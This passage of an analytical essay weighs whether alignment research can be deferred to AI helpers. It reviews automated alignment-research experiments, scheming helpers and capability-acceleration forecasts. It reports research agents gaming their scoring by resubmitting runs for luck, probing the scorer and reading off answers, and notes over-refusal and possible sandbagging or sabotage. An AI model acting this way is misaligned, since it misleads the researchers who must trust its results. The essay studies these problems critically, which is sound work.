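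Researchers can study this without waiting for a superintelligence. One way is to give non-experts questions that normally only experts can answer, and see whether AI help leads them to the experts' answers. Carlsmith suggests hiding recent string theory results from a model and asking physicists from other fields to recover them with its help. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest trying to replace a huge body of AI research with a few new experiments that capture most of its findings, so that people could check the experiments properly.

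### When the helper may be working against the check

All of this is harder if the helper might be scheming. A model optimising for approval makes whatever errors happen to get past its reviewers, but a schemer can choose the errors that do the most damage. It can also behave well in every test it recognises. Carlsmith notes that scientists have rarely had to evaluate research by colleagues who were trying to sabotage it, so the good record of ordinary science is less reassuring here. A schemer can also withhold good ideas, and checking the work it hands over won't reveal them.

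Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first AIs able to do this research won't be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble the models of early 2025, which he thought were very unlikely to be scheming. If they are schemers, developers may be able to detect the scheming or train it away. If that fails, developers could still contain the AI and try to get useful work out of it, but he finds this frightening and says they should first look for a different plan. People could put little weight on evidence that such an AI meant well, so they would have to rely on checking its work, which is a reason to use it for experiments and proofs rather than strategy and safety cases. He would use it only until people had learned how to rule out scheming in the next one.

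## What AI systems have done so far in alignment research

The argument for deferral has a third premise, that AI helpers will do alignment work far faster than people do now. In 2026 several groups tested this by giving AI agents real research problems. The agents solved some of them quickly and made little progress on others, so it matters which kind of alignment work each experiment covered.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research is theory and judgement about what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares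 empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

He counts the design of benchmarks as conceptual research, even though researchers now do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. An agent that discovers a training method that raises a model's score on an honesty test is doing empirical research, but deciding whether the test measures honesty is conceptual. He expects AI to automate empirical research without special effort, because it takes much the same skills as research on AI capabilities. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no clear signal of what counts as progress.

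### A weak teacher and a strong student

In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the empirical problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels so that the strong model outperforms the weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AIs smarter than they are. In this study, the weak and strong models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

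If *W* is the teacher's performance, *C* the student's performance after training on correct labels, and *S* its performance after training with only the teacher's help, the score is

(*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap.

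Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about and then on the rest. The researchers say that understanding and verifying such ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have.

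The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In the coding version of the problem, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they blocked the old ones. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

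Results on new problems are better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human result. Their second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code, apparently because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were poor on code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the system Anthropic uses to train its products. The method improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work on.

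Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, since a single number measures success. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can quickly find good ideas for problems like that, but much weaker evidence that the ideas will work on the models people use.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure and asked agents to train them out of small open models. For each failure, they withheld one benchmark from the agents and used it to check whether a fix worked more widely.

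| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the unseen benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback on new questions |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in its data | Use of tools as an agent |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for extra advantage | Unfamiliar text adventures |
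| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | A different privacy regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics |
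| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Each search begins with four "librarian" agents, which read the literature and write a shared survey of known methods. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same failure in parallel. Each agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, ranks a few candidate methods, and describes the top one in a short paper without results. Another copy of Claude checks the code against the paper and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passes, the agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores it. The agent shares the result with the others and repeats the process for up to 48 hours.

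A method's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall, so an agent can't do well by fixing the failure on one test alone.

When the researchers gave agents only one prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. The method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made results 12% worse on a third.

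With several benchmarks, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method also beat the original model on the unseen benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The new models also did better on almost every failure when tested with Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and a judge rates the worst of it.

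More work on the benchmarks didn't always make the models safer. On prompt injection, a method from the middle of the leaderboard gained 6.2 points on Petri's ten-point scale, and the top method gained only 0.4 more. On deception, the top method was no better than the mid-ranked one. Chen and colleagues checked this for only two failures and a few methods each, so they can't tell whether the benefit levels off.

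The fixes probably also reduced the model's capabilities somewhat. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but they used so few test questions that a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points before they could be sure of it. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic announced that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but this test could not establish that.

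Chen and colleagues worded their paper more carefully in a later version. They first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", meaning that people already understand the failures well enough to measure them. They also now refer to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, where they had written that an "objective benchmark" decides whether a fix works. The new wording is more accurate because every result in the paper depends on people having chosen suitable tests.

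The experiment also depended on short training runs. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take about three days on one processor. Some failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days. If each test of a fix for those took a week, 150 attempts, one after another, would take almost three years. Chen and colleagues raise this problem and suggest training a model to predict which experiments are worth running.

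### One idea against 150 attempts

The comparison with people attracted attention because the agents won easily. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

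But each person wrote down a method, the research team carried it out, and the person never saw the result. If a good idea made the model slightly too bad at mathematics, its inventor couldn't find out and adjust it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents failed that check too, but they could try something else.

The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts on each failure, which makes their advantage look larger than it is. If 150 equally good methods were measured with a typical random error of five points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Luck can't explain the agents' whole advantage, though, because their methods also worked on unseen tests.

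The agents' lead over human researchers on deception depends heavily on which ideas one compares. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The two had nearly the same core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples.

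A fairer test of who has better ideas would compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals, before either side had seen any scores. The agents needed several hours of searching, which suggests that they might not win. Another fair test would give people as many attempts as the agents, but that would be expensive, because the researchers paid people $150 an hour and an agent costs about $4 an hour to run. This difference in cost is the important result for deferral, because a developer that can afford to try 150 of its AI helpers' ideas and keep the best doesn't need helpers with better ideas than people.

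In another comparison, 30 teams of agents that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues had found that different starting points helped a lot, but those starting points were deliberately vague, such as a suggestion to look inside the model. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five specific human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the search was more varied at first than when all five agents shared one idea. The extra variety was gone within about 20 attempts, and the results were no better.

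All of the agents started with a survey of human research and mostly refined what they found there, so these results don't show that they could do without such research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. In one trial of each setup, agents without internet access closed 29% of the gap with the survey and 21% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the third premise for problems that people have already studied and measured, where most of the remaining work is trying things out.

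### Training a model close to release

The same paper includes an early example of direct work. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and asked it to reduce all ten failures at once. The unfinished model had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models before release. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but couldn't change the training method.

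In about 60 hours, the AI system tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. According to Anthropic, that made the set roughly 15,000 times as efficient as the company's own alignment procedure.

That comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it chose its winner by the score on this audit. The audit covered only ten failures, and Anthropic has to prevent many others. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model may go through. A model could therefore score close to the released one on the audit and still be much less safe to release.

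Even so, this is more encouraging for deferral than the work on small models. The experiment tried, on a small scale, the plan of having each generation of AI help align a more capable successor, and the weaker model made measurable progress. But the two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and people chose the failures and the audit. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how an AI would do with a much stronger successor, or whether it could notice a danger that nobody had asked it to look for.

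These experiments offer almost no evidence about other kinds of direct work. Cotton-Barratt has in mind AIs that search a developer's training data for anything harmful, or that help align themselves by reflecting on how they ought to change. The Anthropic experiments tested neither. The closest they came was monitoring the research agents, which found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by luck. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things the agents would.

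### Questions without a score

In both Anthropic experiments, the agents tried to raise a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to write its own paper, which the original authors then reviewed.

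One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other, which has less to do with alignment, was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. On a scale from one to six, the authors gave the agents' papers a two and a one, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and much like their own.

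Both agents stopped exploring early when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no such detector could exist, with 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

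In fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer that came with the system never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Kirgis and colleagues see some hope in this, because an AI that can recognise bad research could help train agents to do better. But both papers deserved rejection, so the results don't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

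These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well on the ten failures. In that work, a leaderboard showed an agent within an hour or so that an idea had failed, but these agents had to decide what would count as failure and whether the idea or the test was at fault. The expert who reviewed the personas paper objected that the agent seemed to have picked the traits by hand and that one of its measures might be circular. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, these are conceptual mistakes, and they spoiled a project that was otherwise mostly empirical.

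Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and each had already answered the same question in a different way. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. To check that the particular model or its software hadn't caused the mistakes, the researchers repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used its whole model budget in about two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it did find a realistic dataset. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

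*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) sounds more optimistic but is compatible with these results. By its own measurements, OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could save alignment researchers a lot of time, but people still have to define the tasks, set the priorities and direct the work, and OpenAI's claim is about AI research in general.

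A shared benchmark would make it easier to see how good models are at safety research. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a large benchmark of tasks whose numerical results anyone can check, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks. AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench already cover narrower areas. The larger benchmark could show which tasks people can delegate to which models, and might expose a model that deliberately does worse at safety work. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, so a high score would be evidence of skill at empirical research and some direct work, but not at conceptual research.

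None of these experiments tested conceptual research by itself. The closest evidence is that the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied failed, which is discouraging but indirect. So far, no experiment supports the third premise for conceptual research, and the other two kinds of work depend on conceptual research.

In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in an open model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring version got 48 points, partly by refusing harmless requests more often. The researchers had expected this and set a limit on such refusals in advance, and the best version they accepted scored 22. Without that limit, the agents' search would have produced a less useful model with more than twice the score.

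People can set a limit like this only for a problem they have thought of. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, so the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues have so far only proposed training a model on the failures of earlier AI systems to predict what might go wrong in the next one, so that people could write the tests in time.

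## How long the work takes against how long there is

The fourth premise of the argument for deferral is that AI helpers will have enough time to finish the work. They could be safe to use, good at alignment research and far faster than people, and still not finish before dangerous systems arrive, in which case deferral is foreclosed.

Fast development can rule out this approach even while the research seems to be going well. A developer might have excellent AI assistants and a half-finished method that would have worked, but need eight more months than it has. Even completed research can come too late. If a company takes three months to retrain its models with a new method, it can't use one discovered two months before the danger arrives. The deadline for the research is the last date on which developers can still act on the results, and it may pass without anyone noticing.

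### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple model shows how much the premise requires. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and its letters have different meanings from those in earlier formulas. Suppose the necessary alignment work would take *D* years at today's pace. AI can't speed up a share *f* of it, and does the rest *m* times as fast. The work then takes

*D* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*m*)

years. The share *f* might include training runs that take weeks however clever the researcher is, tests for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, and decisions that people insist on making themselves.

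The time available is the useful period, when AI can greatly help but can't yet overpower people. If this period lasts for *k* doublings of capability and each doubling takes time *d*, people have *kd* in total. One way to count doublings is by the length of task an AI can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this by how long the task would take a skilled person. Recent estimates of the doubling time include 89 days and about four months.

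Let *D* be ten years, *m* be 20 and *k* be five. Five doublings would multiply the length of the jobs an AI can do by 32, from one working day to more than six weeks.

| Share AI can't speed up | Time the work takes | If doublings take 4 months (20 months in all) | If doublings take 89 days (14.6 months in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.4 months | Done with 2.6 months to spare | 2.8 months late |
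| 30% | 40 months | 20 months late | 25 months late |

The share of the work that AI can't speed up matters more than the speed of the AI helpers. If that share is 10%, it takes a year however fast the helpers are. Raising the helpers' speed from 20 to 40 times that of people saves less than three months, while cutting the share from 10% to 5% saves almost six. With these numbers, the work finishes in time only if the share is below about 12% when doublings take four months, or below about 7.5% when they take 89 days.

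A six-month slowdown would give people enough time to finish in the case where the share is 10% and doublings take 89 days, because they would then have 20.6 months for 17.4 months of work. They would still have far too little time in either case with a share of 30%.

Half a year of early work could do as much as the slowdown, but only if people spend it on the part that AI can't speed up, where it saves the full six months. Spent on the rest, it saves about nine days, because the AI helpers would have done the same work 20 times as fast. Ord's advice to start with whatever later labour won't do much better therefore matters more when that labour is AI.

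These results depend on guesses about *k*, which nobody has measured, and about how long the work would take at today's pace. The one case in the table that succeeds would fail if *k* were four instead of five, and every case would fail if the work needed 20 years instead of ten. The length of task an AI can complete also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A model that can finish a month-long programming job may be harmless on an isolated computer, and one that manages only shorter tasks may be very good at breaking into other people's machines.

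The model also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, five doublings would take 16.4 months instead of 20, and the successful case would miss its deadline by a month. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI research is starting to speed itself up.

### When AI research speeds itself up

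In 2025 several researchers, including Eth and Davidson, studied a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion called a "software intelligence explosion", in which better AI software keeps speeding up the search for even better software without new chips.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes research assistance, which AI already provides, from a process in which each round of improvements reliably adds to the capacity for the next. Heavy use of AI in research isn't enough to show that the second is happening.

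*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI self-improvement would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

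Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and usually make it harder because researchers have used up the easier ideas. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find improvements. The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Let

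- *a* be the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements;
- *b* be the effect of AI capability on that rate;
- *c* be the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

The acceleration sustains itself if

*a* + *bc* > 1.

The threshold is one because the percentage growth rate is the rate of new improvements divided by the current level of efficiency. If efficiency rises by 1% but improvements arrive only 0.9% faster, that growth rate falls.

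Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.5. If *b* is 1, the total is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 7% slower. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 1.5, the total is 1.15, and each doubling makes growth about 11% faster. A moderate increase in how much AI contributes can therefore make progress speed up when it would otherwise have slowed down.

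In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below one, and steady progress requires more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI, including Eth and Davidson's, that also found the direct effect too weak for research to take off without other feedback loops. Whether AI research can take off by itself depends on how much AI adds to this effect.

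Even full automation of AI research might not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. AIs could do every research job as well as people and still make slower progress each year if ideas became harder to find or experiments had to wait for computing power. The condition for an explosion can also be met while people still do some of the research, so a developer can't treat full automation as the warning sign.

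Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the world is to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and put the threshold at a 15% gain in AI research productivity for each extra point. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied a gain of about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at the threshold.

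In September 2026 they didn't think a self-sustaining acceleration was under way, but they couldn't rule one out in the near future. Both the data and the model were very uncertain, and the 9% figure seemed to be rising.

Fast development can rule out leaving the work to later AI tools even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. If the doubling time fell once, from four months to two, and stayed there, the useful period in the illustration would shrink from 20 months to ten. If the helpers couldn't speed up 10% of the work, that part would take 12 months, so they would finish two months late even if they did the rest instantly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If the useful period lasted three months, the helpers would finish too late even if they could speed up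 all of the work, because ten years of work at 20 times human speed takes six months.

### How fast capabilities are improving

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Its *Featured Research* describes broadly similar rates on nine other benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving.

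In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR revised its tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Task length grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

The fastest of these estimates is also uncertain. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models, which matter most here, have now reached that limit, so their results are the least reliable.

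The result also depends on how often a model has to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its successor, Opus 4.6, was slightly above the trend at 50% and roughly on it at 80%. Work that passes a test may still not be useful. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests.

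None of this shows that AI caused the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress for a few years and then stop. Finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development requires evidence from inside the companies.

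Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the share doesn't measure the speed of progress. If the quarter Claude leads is the easy part, the rest may still determine how long the work takes.

Other figures from Anthropic also indicate that AI is speeding up its work, but they differ on how much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, provided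 that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree.

In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic also acknowledged to investors that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Inc. Russia reports that an amended version cited internal assessments indicating that Anthropic might very soon reach a dramatic acceleration of progress through AI, though the company had not judged any existing model to be past that threshold.

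Self-improving AI seems to be part of Anthropic's business plan as well as a risk listed in its S-1 filing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company would lose to its rivals without it. The warning alone would be weaker evidence that Anthropic expects to build such AI, because companies list many unlikely risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a dramatic warning can also be good advertising.

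### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to data on training and computing power and to scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about fifteen employees.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the long extracts that thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from the assessment, they wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

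The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this estimate depends on the method. METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The lower figure may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

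METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

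Anthropic's staff reported a much bigger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

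Taken at face value, the two figures mean that AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast but the whole only twice as fast. The part it doesn't speed up must then be about 45% of the original work, so the ten years of alignment work in the illustration would still take nearly five years. This calculation is crude, since both figures are uncertain and faster progress isn't the same as more research. But it suggests that a researcher's impression of working 12 times as fast is a poor basis for a timetable for solving alignment.

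METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose results people can easily check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, further automation could speed up progress more. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident.

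*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and shows that it also fits a sudden jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.63 times as fast as before. A single jump uses up part of the period when later AI tools could help with alignment once, whereas faster growth shortens all the time that remains. The redrawn chart includes both, so the acceleration looks smaller but is still present.

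Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted that METR did not think AI alone could yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

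This is still the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because METR saw data that no other outside group had seen and says it took no payment. METR had also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But we can't tell from one company's progress on well-specified tasks how quickly AI is becoming dangerous.

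### Forecasts from one year to several decades

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, thinks very little time may be left. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if development didn't slow down. He meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

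According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion, which would leave the least possible time for the work. Christiano knows the field well and doesn't see a better plan already in place.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected it in 2047.

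Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition of AGI, which requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. An AI could be dangerous long before it was better than nearly every lawyer, teacher and therapist. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's dates are good evidence that many informed people don't expect a sudden change, but they are a poor guide to when the useful period will end.

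A simple model that Kwa published in February 2026 falls between these views. In it, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That would leave several years, though the model predates METR's work at Anthropic.

Ramez Naam argued against the idea of a sudden acceleration in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were about to take over research, one would expect progress on research itself as well as on benchmarks. His essay came before METR's assessment, which included unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably see a jump at Mythos and no other change in the trend.

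Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could keep research from speeding up indefinitely. AI agents may lack the judgement to choose promising problems, in which case they would have to wait for people to do it. There may not be enough good data, although some researchers think most improvements in algorithms get more out of existing data.

Computing power may be the tightest limit. A thousand new AI researchers can propose a thousand experiments a day, but if the company has enough chips to run only ten, most will have to wait. Past improvements in algorithms have also depended on growing amounts of computing power, and limits on electricity or money may slow that growth. METR saw no evidence that this would happen within a year, but it was unsure.

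A shortage of computing power could strongly favour deferral. Many alignment experiments need much less computing power than capabilities experiments do, so abundant AI labour might speed up alignment research more than the capabilities research it has to stay ahead of. This advantage would shrink if the important alignment experiments required training or running the largest models.

Slower progress would help in the illustration too. If doublings took seven months, as in METR's original estimate, the useful period would last 35 months. That is about twice as long as the work takes if AI can't speed up 10% of it, and only five months too short if it can't speed up 30%. But Karnofsky's distinction between distance in time and distance in technology still applies. A late date for AGI doesn't help if the useful period lasts only a few months.

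### If AI learns capabilities research first

The illustration has assumed that helpers become good at alignment research as soon as the useful period begins. AI may become good at capabilities research first, because that work has clearer scores to train on. METR found its doubling of speed on well-specified tasks and said it was less certain what this meant for broader tasks, and alignment research includes some of the broadest.

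Even a short lag between AI speeding up capabilities research and becoming useful for alignment could rule out leaving the work to later tools. In the successful case in the table, the work finishes with 2.6 months to spare. With a six-month lag, only 14 of the 20 months remain, and the work takes 17.4. The lag Africa estimated for theoretical work would have this effect if the theory were essential.

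If people spend the six-month lag on the work that AI can't speed up, the remaining work takes only 11.4 months, and they finish in time after all. This won't work if that part has to come last, as a final check of the helpers' results would. The possible time savings are still a good reason to find out early which parts of alignment research AI is likely to be slow at, and to have people who can do them.

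Uneven abilities might also make AI less dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter for most other work. An AI could become excellent at making training more efficient without becoming much better at persuasion, strategy or running a company. The feedback loop could then speed up without bringing a takeover much closer, and it might stall if some algorithmic improvements required broader abilities.

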